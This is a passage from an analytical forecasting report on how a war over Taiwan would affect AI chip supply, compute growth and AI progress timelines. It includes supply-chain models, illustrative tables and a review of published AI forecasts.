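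Tzavellas and Wei (2024), in *Trade and War*, reach a related result with a mathematical model in which two states bargain. Each state knows how much damage a war would do to both economies but not what the other would settle for. The chance of war depends on each state's position in the world's production network, not just on how open it is to trade. This supports the idea that a small volume of trade in chips could matter a great deal, but the result comes from a model rather than from observations of Taiwan.

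According to *Globalization & Conflict*, local groups may fight over a strait or other strategic place on a trade route when major powers have little interest in it, but heavy world trade gives those powers a stake in keeping it calm. Taiwan's fabs are similar in that much of the world depends on them, but China, one of the major powers with a stake in Taiwan, is also the country that might attack it.

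None of this gives a number that a forecaster can apply to Taiwan. The disputes in the statistical studies include threats and minor clashes, while the forecast is about an invasion or a blockade. The studies also measure total trade, while chips are a single product that is unusually hard to replace. Taiwan is also a special case because China regards the island as its own territory. Even Russia's invasion of Ukraine is only a loose comparison, because Russia found other buyers for much of its energy and had no equivalent of TSMC to lose.

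### Fear of war and other common causes

War and dispersal could also be correlated because fear of war leads companies and governments to move chip production. Companies moved little of it at first after American officials warned their executives, even though, according to Jacobs, a 2022 industry report projected that US economic output would fall 11% if Taiwan's chip supply were cut off. The US government then turned to tariffs, stakes in companies and direct demands on executives.

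If those fears are well founded, dispersal will be more common in futures that were already dangerous. The following table shows 200 equally likely futures, half tense and half calm. Within each group, war is equally common whether production is concentrated or dispersed, so the location of the fabs has no effect on war.

| | Dispersed futures | Wars among them | Concentrated futures | Wars among them |
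|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Calm | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 80 | 20 (25%) | 120 | 20 (17%) |

War is still more common overall in the dispersed futures, at 25% against 17% in the concentrated ones, because most of the dispersed futures are tense. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that dispersal had raised the risk by about half.

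Rivalry between the United States and China is probably the most important factor affecting both chip concentration and the risk of war. It leads to tariffs and subsidies that move fabs to America, export controls that reduce China's stake in Taiwan's chip industry, and a military competition that could end in war. But a worried Taiwanese government might keep TSMC's newest processes at home to preserve the island's importance, in which case chip production would be more concentrated in futures with more tension.

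Rapid AI progress could raise the risk of war, because it makes the fabs more valuable to the United States and could make Beijing more afraid of falling behind. It could also either increase or reduce concentration. It gives TSMC the money and customers to build abroad, but if AI companies want more chips as soon as possible, TSMC may build mostly in Taiwan, where it can finish a fab faster.

### The balance of the evidence

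| Mechanism | Effect of dispersal on the chance of war | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China needs the chips | Raises it slightly, by softening the world slump | Weak to moderate: the cost to China would be real, but its weight in Beijing's decisions is unknown |
| China could capture working fabs | Lowers it slightly | Weak: captured fabs would probably produce little for years |
| The US and its allies would defend their supply | Raises the chance of an invasion; could lower the chance of a US-China war | Moderate: the American interest is clear, but the willingness to fight for it is not |
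| Stopping the fabs would slow US AI | Lowers it once the US can manage without Taiwan | Weak: an inference from incentives |
| Export controls leave China less to lose | None directly; they weaken the deterrent effect of concentration | Moderate for the reduced dependence, weak for any effect on war |
| Waiting looks worse while production moves | Raises it until the move is complete | Weak: the theory is well developed, but this shift is slow |
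| Sovereignty and domestic politics decide | Almost none | Fairly strong that they matter most, weaker that chips don't matter at all |

It is not known whether concentration makes war more or less likely overall. Some of the mechanisms in the table would raise the risk and others would lower it, and most of the evidence for them is analysts' opinion about what Beijing and Washington would do. There is better evidence that politics matters more than chips, which suggests that the overall effect is small in either direction. For an invasion before 2030, the case that efforts to disperse production raise the risk is slightly stronger than the case that they lower it, because the United States would still depend on Taiwan while China could see that dependence ending. For the 2030s, neither case is stronger.

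## How much compute a war would remove

A war over Taiwan would stop the production of new chips but leave most existing ones running, because most of them are in American data centres. The amount of compute a war would remove is therefore much easier to estimate than the likelihood of war. A forecaster mainly has to count installed chips separately from new ones.

### Installed chips and new output

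Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 processors, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had tripled in a year.

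It is more cautious to start with slower growth. An older estimate from Epoch AI had the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If the stock at the start of a year is 1, normal production at that rate adds 1.3 by the end. A war that removed 90% of the new output would leave

1 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.13

times the old stock, and a war that removed 40% would leave 1 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.78. To express the shortfall as time, find how long normal growth would take to lift the reduced stock to 2.3:

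years of growth lost = ln(2.3 ÷ reduced stock) ÷ ln(2.3),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The answer is 0.85 years for the 90% loss and 0.31 years for the 40% loss.

Growth is now faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. In October, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, total capacity grows at the same rate, so 2.6 is a sensible central value.

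| Growth in a normal year | Stock if 90% of new output is lost | Years lost | Stock if 40% of new output is lost | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.78 | 0.31 |
| 2.6-fold | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| 3-fold | 1.20 | 0.83 | 2.20 | 0.28 |

The growth rate changes the number of missing chips but hardly affects the time lost. If the stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents, a 90% cut in new chips removes about 23 million in a year of 2.3-fold growth and 36 million in a year of threefold growth.

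A second year of war delays compute growth by about as much as the first. Suppose the compute stock would have grown 2.6-fold a year without a war, and the surviving factories produce 10% of the first year's planned output in each year of war. After two years the stock is 1.32 times its prewar level instead of 6.76 times, a loss of 1.7 years of growth.

Running compute would keep growing for a while even if the supply of new chips stopped completely, because data centres take time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The other 4 to 8 million would be enough to raise running compute by a quarter to two thirds. Some of them might still have been in Taiwan, since a chip designer can record a sale when it delivers chips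 to a server maker.

### The weakest stage

The production stage with the least surviving capacity limits the output of finished AI chips. In the earlier example, 40% of wafer production but only 10% of packaging lay outside the war zone, so at most 10% of output could continue. Output therefore falls by at least 90%, the loss used in the stock calculation, even though only 60% of wafer production stops.

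This limit assumes that AI chips keep the share of each stage that they had before the war. They might get more, because AI companies could outbid phone and laptop makers for the surviving capacity. Let s be the share of a stage's capacity that survives, and a the share of that stage's capacity that AI chips used before the war. If AI companies took over everything that survived, then

surviving output ≤ min(1, s₁ ÷ a₁, s₂ ÷ a₂, …),

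with one term for each stage.

Outbidding other buyers would help AI chip designers a great deal with wafers, but very little with advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers, but more than 90% of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The table combines those estimates with invented figures for the share of supply that survives a war. Its last two columns assume that AI chips take 60% of the relevant wafers.

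| Stage | Capacity that survives | AI's share before the war | Limit on AI output | AI's share with 60% of wafers | Limit on AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 15% | 12% | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| Packaging | 10% | 90% | 11% | 90% | 11% |
| Memory | 95% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Packaging limits output to 11% in both cases. If 45% of packaging capacity survived instead, output could reach 50% in the first case but only 25% in the second, because wafers would run short.

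### How much room is left to outbid other buyers

The 60% is close to the current figure for the newest chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their count includes the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. AI's share of all leading-edge wafers is lower, because these include the 5 nm family, but it is probably well above its 2025 level of 12%. The 3 nm figure is the better guide for a future war because all the main families of AI processor moved to that process in 2026.

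AI chips took up a tiny part of leading-edge chip production in 2023. A common estimate puts Nvidia's share of wafers at about 0.5%, and sales data roughly support this. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about a million H100s and H800s (the version for China) that year. About 60 fit on a wafer, so Nvidia needed some 17,000 wafers, before allowing for defects. That is 0.5% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that the world produced at 3–5 nm in the year to August 2025. Production was lower in 2023, so the true share may have been nearer 1%.

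Tom's Hardware's *Analyst estimates Nvidia is now TSMC's second largest customer* puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's 2023 revenue at 11%. That is a different measure, since the revenue also covered packaging and Nvidia's gaming chips.

TSMC also had spare capacity then. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in 2023 that TSMC's 5 nm lines were less than 70% full and that Nvidia had no problem getting more wafers. By contrast, Chiam and colleagues expected the 3 nm lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC had no empty cleanroom space for more machines.

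AI companies have become stronger bidders over the same period. In 2023 Sanders thought that Nvidia probably couldn't outbid Apple for scarce wafers, because Apple would lose about $10 billion of profit a month without chips. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* predicts that Apple will have to keep fighting for capacity over the next year or two. Nvidia would probably win a wartime auction, but it would gain much less by winning than it would have in 2023. If 10% of wafer production survived and AI had been using 0.5%, AI output could in principle continue in full. If AI had been using 86%, its output would fall to 12% of normal even if AI companies bought every surviving wafer.

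Phone chips are the largest remaining source of 3 nm wafers for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 phone wafers planned for 2026 to AI would yield about 0.7 million more Nvidia Rubin processors, or 1.5 million TPUv7s, if there were enough memory and packaging. This would help in an ordinary shortage but very little in a war, because TSMC makes those phone chips in Taiwan too.

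Memory makers have more room to switch from consumer devices to AI, which would matter if a war cut production in South Korea. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of storage, so the freed capacity would meet about a quarter of that demand.

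AI developers can also outbid other users for chips already in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its rival xAI. If two developers together started with 20% and could rent everything else, they could grow fivefold without any new chips. Growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, they would reach that limit in about 14 months. They could never rent everything, though, and the compute they gained would come from other users of AI.

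### Stocks and other foundries

Chips stockpiled outside Taiwan would delay the loss. The 2022 industry report that Mickle describes found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to keep operating for several months. But that figure is an average across all kinds of products, and AI companies usually install their processors as fast as they can get them. A stockpile equal to three months of normal purchases would replace roughly a quarter of one year's lost output before it ran out.

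Some chips are always partway through production. Epoch AI assumes that a fab makes the logic part of an AI processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If fabs stopped and everything else continued, shipments could go on for about 16 weeks. But most of this unfinished work is in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis reported that in 2023 Nvidia ordered wafers early and left them in TSMC's "die bank" until packaging lines were free. Such a reserve helps when packaging is scarce, but customers couldn't reach it during a blockade.

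Moving a design to Samsung or Intel takes much longer than using up a stockpile. In the 2023 discussion of his forecast, Sanders said Nvidia would bid for Samsung's capacity while Samsung tried to get out of commitments to other customers. Engineers from both companies would then adapt the design to Samsung's process, make new masks (the templates that carry the circuit pattern) and fix the early defects. To match the old volume, Samsung would still have to build new fabs without knowing whether the war would spread. Sanders expected all this to take "a handful of years", which roughly matches Wei's figure of five years for switching foundries.

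The available capacity is also small. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung, Intel and everyone else together have only about 10% of the world's advanced production. Even if they dropped all their other customers, they could supply only a fraction of what AI companies buy today.

Companies can save some of that time by preparing before a war. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is sending its AI5 and AI6 chips to both Samsung and TSMC, and that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. A chip that two foundries already make needs no redesign when one of them stops. Nvidia has used the American company Amkor to package some H200 processors, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging method to different degrees. TSMC has also sent packaging work to ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, but both are Taiwanese, so they would help much less in a war than in a shortage.

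### Blockade, invasion and wider war

The amount of compute a war removes depends at least as much on how long production stays down as on how much of it stops. A quarantine might remove very little. If Chinese officers inspected every cargo and held the chips for two weeks, data centres would still get every shipment, only two weeks late.

A blockade could stop exports completely while leaving the fabs intact. Taiwan gets between 30% and 40% of its electricity from gas, which arrives by sea, while TSMC uses only about 8% of the island's power, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). The government could therefore keep the fabs running for longer than most of the economy, though the fabs would eventually need chemicals and spare parts too. Once the blockade ended, finished and partly finished chips would leave first, and newly started ones would follow about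 four months later.

Recovering from an invasion could mean building new fabs elsewhere, which would take four or five years to reach full output. If a wider war also stopped suppliers in South Korea and Japan, companies trying to rebuild would be short of materials and engineers who know how to run a leading-edge fab.

No country has ever blockaded or invaded a leading chipmaker, so any durations are guesses. The ones below are invented. They assume that output stays at zero in the war zone for some time and then climbs back steadily, so that half of normal output is lost on average during the recovery:

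months of world output lost = share of output in the war zone × (months at zero + half the months of recovery).

| War event | At zero | Recovery | Concentrated world | Dispersed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, fabs intact | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months lost (90% in the war zone) | 4 months lost (40%) |
| Invasion, fabs unusable | 4 years | 2 years | 54 months lost (90%) | 24 months lost (40%) |
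| Wider war | 5 years | 3 years | 78 months lost (100%) | 47 months lost (60%) |

Dispersal reduces the loss by about four months of output in the blockade and two and a half years in the invasion. The kind of war matters even more, since an invasion in the dispersed world removes three times as much output as a blockade in the concentrated one.

The longer figures leave out the new capacity that companies outside the war zone would build during those years, which makes them too high. But they also understate the loss by counting output at the prewar rate. Sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so without a war the world would have made far more chips in the third or fourth year than in the first.

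### Estimates of the economic loss

Published estimates measure the damage in money rather than compute. The best-known comes from the confidential 2022 report that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association. According to Mickle, who reviewed the report, it projected that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States $2.5 trillion (11% of output) and China $2.8 trillion (16%). He adds that Bloomberg Economics estimates a conflict would cost the world more than $10 trillion.

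These figures measure different things. The McKinsey report estimated only the effect of losing chips, while a war would also interrupt shipping, finance and trade with China. The report was also written with an audience in mind, since Biden administration officials, who wanted subsidies for American fabs, had encouraged the industry to commission it. Its numbers may still be right, but no version is public, so readers can't check its assumption about how quickly companies would find substitutes.

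A forecaster can't work out the loss of AI chips from an 11% fall in output. The report dates from before the AI boom, when the chips that mattered most to the economy were in phones, cars and ordinary servers. AI could lose far more than 11% of its new compute. A depression could also reduce new compute, because companies that spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres would have less to spend. The two losses don't simply add up, because a shortage of money makes little difference while there are hardly any chips to buy. Once production recovers, it may slow the rebuilding.

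### When several regions fail together

Spreading production over several regions protects the supply only if one event doesn't stop them all. Suppose that four regions can each make AI chips from start to finish, and that each has a 5% chance of a long stoppage in a given year. If the stoppages are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%,

and the chance that all four stop is

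0.05⁴ = 0.0006%,

or about once in 160,000 years. With four regions, some disruption is fairly common but a total loss practically never happens.

Now suppose that a tenth of each region's 5% annual risk comes from a single cause that stops all four, such as a world war. The chance of losing all four is then at least 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. That is 800 times as high as before, although each region's own risk is still 5%.

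Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. They use it for backup equipment, such as emergency pumps that could all fail from one flood or design fault. Beta (β) is the fraction of each unit's failure risk that comes from causes that disable every unit at once.

| β | Chance of at least one stoppage | Chance of a total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
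| 1% | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 1.5% |

As β rises, years with some disruption become slightly rarer, while total losses become much more common. Adding a fifth region would barely change the 0.5% chance of a total loss, but cutting β from 10% to 5% would halve it.

For chips, β reflects dependence on Taiwan as well as the spread of fighting. Arizona's fabs are far from any likely battlefield, but they rely on Taiwanese engineers and packaging, so a war confined to the island could interrupt them too. Training local engineers and building packaging plants in Arizona would lower β even if the number of fabs stayed the same.

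The model is crude because a shared cause stops either every region or none. It can't represent a war that closed factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan but spared those in the United States. A forecaster can include such cases by giving each kind of war its own probability and list of affected regions. For example, if the chance of an invasion of Taiwan is 5% a year and one invasion in five would spread to South Korea and Japan, the chance of losing all three in a given year from this cause alone is 1%.

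### The Iran war as a test

In 2026 a different war strained part of the supply chain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. On 10 April, two days after a ceasefire was announced, Epoch AI published its expectations for AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The author called them tentative.

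| Part of the supply chain | The shock by April 2026 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power for Asian fabs | Loss of 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas; gas prices up about 70% in Europe and Asia | Fabs very likely keep running |
| Helium, which cools wafers | Loss of about a third of world supply | Chipmakers outbid other users |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Iranian attacks on Oracle and Amazon sites | Possible delays and cancellations |
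| Investment from the Gulf | Much lower oil exports | Perhaps the most important direct effect, but not critical |

Epoch AI was confident that the fabs could withstand higher power prices because they are so profitable. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, and both TSMC and SK Hynix have operating margins above 50%. Power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production. Existing data centres in Europe and Asia could also afford higher power prices, but a 10–20% rise in total costs might be enough to stop some planned ones from being built.

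The same reasoning applied to helium, though with less certainty. South Korea said its helium reserves would last through June, and its memory makers were trying to buy more from the United States.

Iran had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre being built for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than one gigawatt. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, a small part of total AI investment.

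Chip production does seem to have held up well during the crisis. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, and the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Given the lag of about 16 weeks, fabs probably made at least part of that silicon during the crisis. Epoch AI found some signs that growth in new compute had slowed since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

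This is good evidence that a moderate energy shock doesn't stop AI chip production, but it doesn't show how a year-long closure would have affected the fabs. Chip sales also can't show what happened to data-centre projects or investment in the Gulf, where Epoch AI expected the larger effects.

Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies that a year-long closure of Hormuz could push European gas to almost four times its price before the war. That would still be below the peak Europe reached in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. As far as Epoch AI's author knew, even that peak hadn't broadly shut down Europe's most profitable factories.

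In both cases the world had less supply to share, but profitable companies could still buy what they needed. In a blockade of Taiwan, gas tankers could not get through at any price. The experience of 2022 and 2026 is therefore a good guide to how fabs in Arizona or South Korea would cope with the side effects of a war over Taiwan, such as more expensive fuel and chemicals, but a poor guide to how fabs in Taiwan would cope.

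## How a loss of compute would delay AI progress

A war that delayed growth in the world's supply of AI chips by a year would probably delay AI progress by less than a year, because AI also improves through better algorithms and companies can move the chips they already have from serving customers to research. But researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would slow too.

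### How much progress comes from compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. A later model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many AI tests into one score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and that software research adds a steady number each year. In August 2026 the best models were gaining 15 points a year from compute and software combined. If the even split still held, compute supplied about 7.5 of those points.

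A better algorithm is of little use until a company trains a model with it, which takes more compute. The August update added this retraining step to the forecasting model, making very fast acceleration less likely.

### From missing chips to months of delay

Take a war that removes 90% of new AI chips for a year, when the world's compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold. This costs 0.84 years of compute growth. If algorithms kept improving at their normal speed, the delay to AI would be

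50% × 0.84 years = 0.42 years,

or five months.

Research would slow down too, though, because by the end of the year companies would have only 45% of the compute they would normally have had. Suppose that the speed of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of compute, so that a quarter of the compute gives half the speed. Progress would then fall to 67% of its normal speed by the end of the year and average 82% over the year, a loss of 0.18 years. The total delay is

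50% × 0.84 + 50% × 0.18 = 0.51 years,

or about six months. The same calculation for longer wars gives:

| Length of the cut-off | Compute growth lost | Algorithmic progress lost | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 years | 0.18 years | 6 months |
| 2 years | 1.7 years | 0.63 years | 14 months |
| 3 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 23 months |

Each further year costs more than the one before, because research falls further behind the compute it would have had.

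The square root is an assumption, and the even split is a rough estimate. The first year would add eight months of delay if compute supplied three quarters of progress, and four months if it supplied one quarter.

The closest published estimate is for a policy, not a war. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI systems improve AI, by a year. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on this research, so the cap would immediately cut its research compute by about three quarters. In the war above, compute would take almost two years to fall that far below where it would otherwise have been. The war should therefore slow progress less than the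 cap would in the first year, which is consistent with the six months.

In a war, companies could move chips from serving customers to research, the opposite of what Larsen and Dean propose. Their example company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers. Moving all of it would increase research compute by 30%, equal to about three months of normal growth. A company that split its compute evenly between customers and research could double its research compute, gaining about nine months. But it could do this only once, and it would give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

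The leading developers are counting on far more new chips than that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecast internally that its data-centre capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Most of the compute it plans to use in 2027 would therefore come from chips it did not have in 2025.

### When AI does the research

The even split applies to a period when people did most of the research. On 5 November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the result. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*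 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

If software research speeds up, new chips contribute a smaller share of total progress. But AI systems that do research also run on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that more compute means both more AI researchers and more parallel experiments. Losing compute could therefore slow software research more than when people did the work.

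These effects roughly cancel in a simple example. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and all of the increase comes from software. Compute growth then supplies only a quarter of progress. Under the square-root assumption, a one-year cut-off delays AI by four months instead of six. If the speed of software research instead falls in direct proportion to compute, the delay is five months.

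### Slack before a deadline

Slack is the time between a milestone's expected arrival without a war and the forecast's deadline. A delay causes derailment only if it is longer than the slack. If a war delays AI by two years, a milestone expected one year before the deadline will miss it by a year, but one expected ten years before the deadline will still arrive eight years early.

People who expect AI milestones sooner should therefore give a lower chance of derailment, even if they agree with others about the risk of war. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2036, the chance of war is 5% a year from 2027, and any war that begins before the milestone delays it by two years. Suppose also that the milestone would otherwise arrive at the end of a year, with each year in the forecast range equally likely.

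| Milestone date without a war | Chance of war by the end of 2036 | Chance that war derails the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 40% | 0% |
| 2027–2036 | 40% | 8% |
| 2032–2036 | 40% | 15% |

Only a milestone due in 2035 or 2036 can miss the deadline. The chance that a war starts first is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹) for the 2035 date and 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) for 2036. In the middle row, each date has a 10% probability, so the chance of derailment is about 8% (10% × 37% + 10% × 40%). The true figures would be somewhat lower, since a war that began a month before the milestone would hardly delay it.

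A forecast that AI will arrive soon is still vulnerable to a loss of compute if its deadline is also soon. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If it is due in October 2027, a delay of just over two months would push it past the end of that year, but only a delay of more than nine years would push it past the end of 2036. Even a fairly mild war could make a forecast with the earlier deadline wrong, but the war would have to start within months.

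These expectations have changed quickly. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argued that war had become more relevant to AI forecasts because some well-known forecasters had moved their central estimates for superhuman AI into the 2030s. Timelines then shortened again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. By November, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

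Others think this is too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than forecast, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, major milestones will arrive later and closer to any given deadline, so war deserves more weight in forecasts.

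Even a few years of slack might not be enough in the worst cases. *Taiwan war timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In February 2025, traders in a very small market on Manifold gave a 19% chance that the best AI chips would offer no more computing per dollar a decade after an invasion than before it.

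### Whether a war could speed AI up

War could also speed up AI progress, since governments at war spend heavily on military research. In the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, traders bet on whether that boost would outweigh the disruption to the chip industry. In December 2025, about 15 traders put the chance at 18%. The market cancels all bets if there is no war, so the 18% is conditional on war. A reader in the 2023 discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast made a similar guess of 20%.

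With so few traders, the market provides little evidence, and its resolution criterion is also weak. If war comes while Metaculus still has an open question on the date of artificial general intelligence, the market will resolve according to that forecast. It will then measure how forecasters react to the war rather than how AI would have developed without one, which one commenter doubted anyone could ever know. Another expected the war to be too short for military research to make up for the lost chips, though the prospect of an invasion was already encouraging work on drones.

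Military spending could pay for research and new fabs, but it couldn't buy chips that nobody was making. The quickest way for a government to help would be to pool existing chips. If giving one developer control of its rivals' data centres raised its compute 2.5-fold, that alone would replace almost a year of normal growth. The developer would then be slightly ahead of schedule after one year of war but well behind after two, because pooling gives a one-time gain while the lost production keeps accumulating. A wartime speed-up is therefore most plausible for a milestone that was already close. If the speed-up let such a milestone meet a deadline it would otherwise have just missed, the result would be a rerailment.

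Leaders who came to see AI as decisive during a war could also target the other side's AI development. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government projects, assassinations and little room for safety research. If the United States and China sabotaged each other heavily enough, AI could arrive much later even with military funding.

### The balance between the United States and China

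Even a war that only slowed AI progress worldwide could change which country leads. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, nearly twice the ratio implied by the estimates that Pham and Scholten cite. The United States needs a steady flow of chips from Taiwan to maintain that advantage. China has far fewer chips, but a war might disrupt its own chip production less.

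Suppose the United States starts with 90 units of compute and China with 10. The war cuts American purchases by 90%, to about 14 units a year. China's fabs add 5 units in the first year, 10 in the second and 20 in the third. After three years the United States has 132 units and China has 45, so the ratio has fallen from 9:1 to about 3:1. If Chinese fabs could add only 2 units a year, China would have 16 units and the ratio would still be about 8:1.

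The second outcome is possible because China also relies on chips from Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that in a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever chips Intel can make. On this view, the United States might keep much of its advantage, depending on how quickly each country's production grows.

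A country's lead in compute also differs from its lead in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US in AI. It argues that losing a large share of compute sets a country back less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. Even so, by the conversion used here, a fall in the American compute advantage from 9:1 to 3:1 is worth about seven months of progress, which could erase the whole American lead in AI.

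The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from them. When American progress slows, Chinese companies have less to copy, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How to pace the US frontier*. Both articles are about a deliberate American slowdown, but a slowdown caused by a chip shortage would have a similar effect.

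*Taiwan war timelines* suggests that if the fabs survived a blockade, Washington might loosen export controls or give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML as part of a deal. American leaders might not see this as a large concession if they didn't think AI was especially important. After such a deal, world chip output could recover fully while the American lead over China continued to shrink.

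### How published AI forecasts treat war

Most AI forecasts leave out the possibility of a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines* says it is reasonable to leave such shocks out of a model, but argues that forecasters should disclose the omission and estimate how likely the shocks are. In *Compute Forecast*, which supplies the compute projections for *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projects from supply-chain bottlenecks that the world's AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year, which assumes that the supply chain keeps working.

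| Forecast | How it treats war | What its dates or figures describe |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | China considers invading or blockading Taiwan, but only in response to the American lead in compute | One fairly fast path without an invasion |
| Dean, April 2025 | Steady growth leaves no room for a long halt in production | Compute if fabs and packaging plants keep running |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | Doesn't name war; assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible | Dates without a government slowdown, and in practice without a war |
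| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Exclude only a substantial deliberate slowdown | Dates if progress continues without a major shock |
| Epoch AI, on growth in 2026 | Uses forecasts of data-centre capacity | Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic if chips arrive on time |

*AI 2027* was later updated to explain that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median was somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures. Some of the slower futures could include a war, but the scenario doesn't give a probability for one.

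It is also unclear whether the assumption in the August 2026 update excludes war. The update's example of something that would slow AI below the feasible speed is government intervention. A war isn't an AI policy, but it could destroy the chips that make fast progress feasible. The authors admit that they were unclear about this in the past. Their supplementary materials implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the authors explicitly assumed the opposite. Their earlier dates are therefore hard to combine with a separate estimate of war risk.

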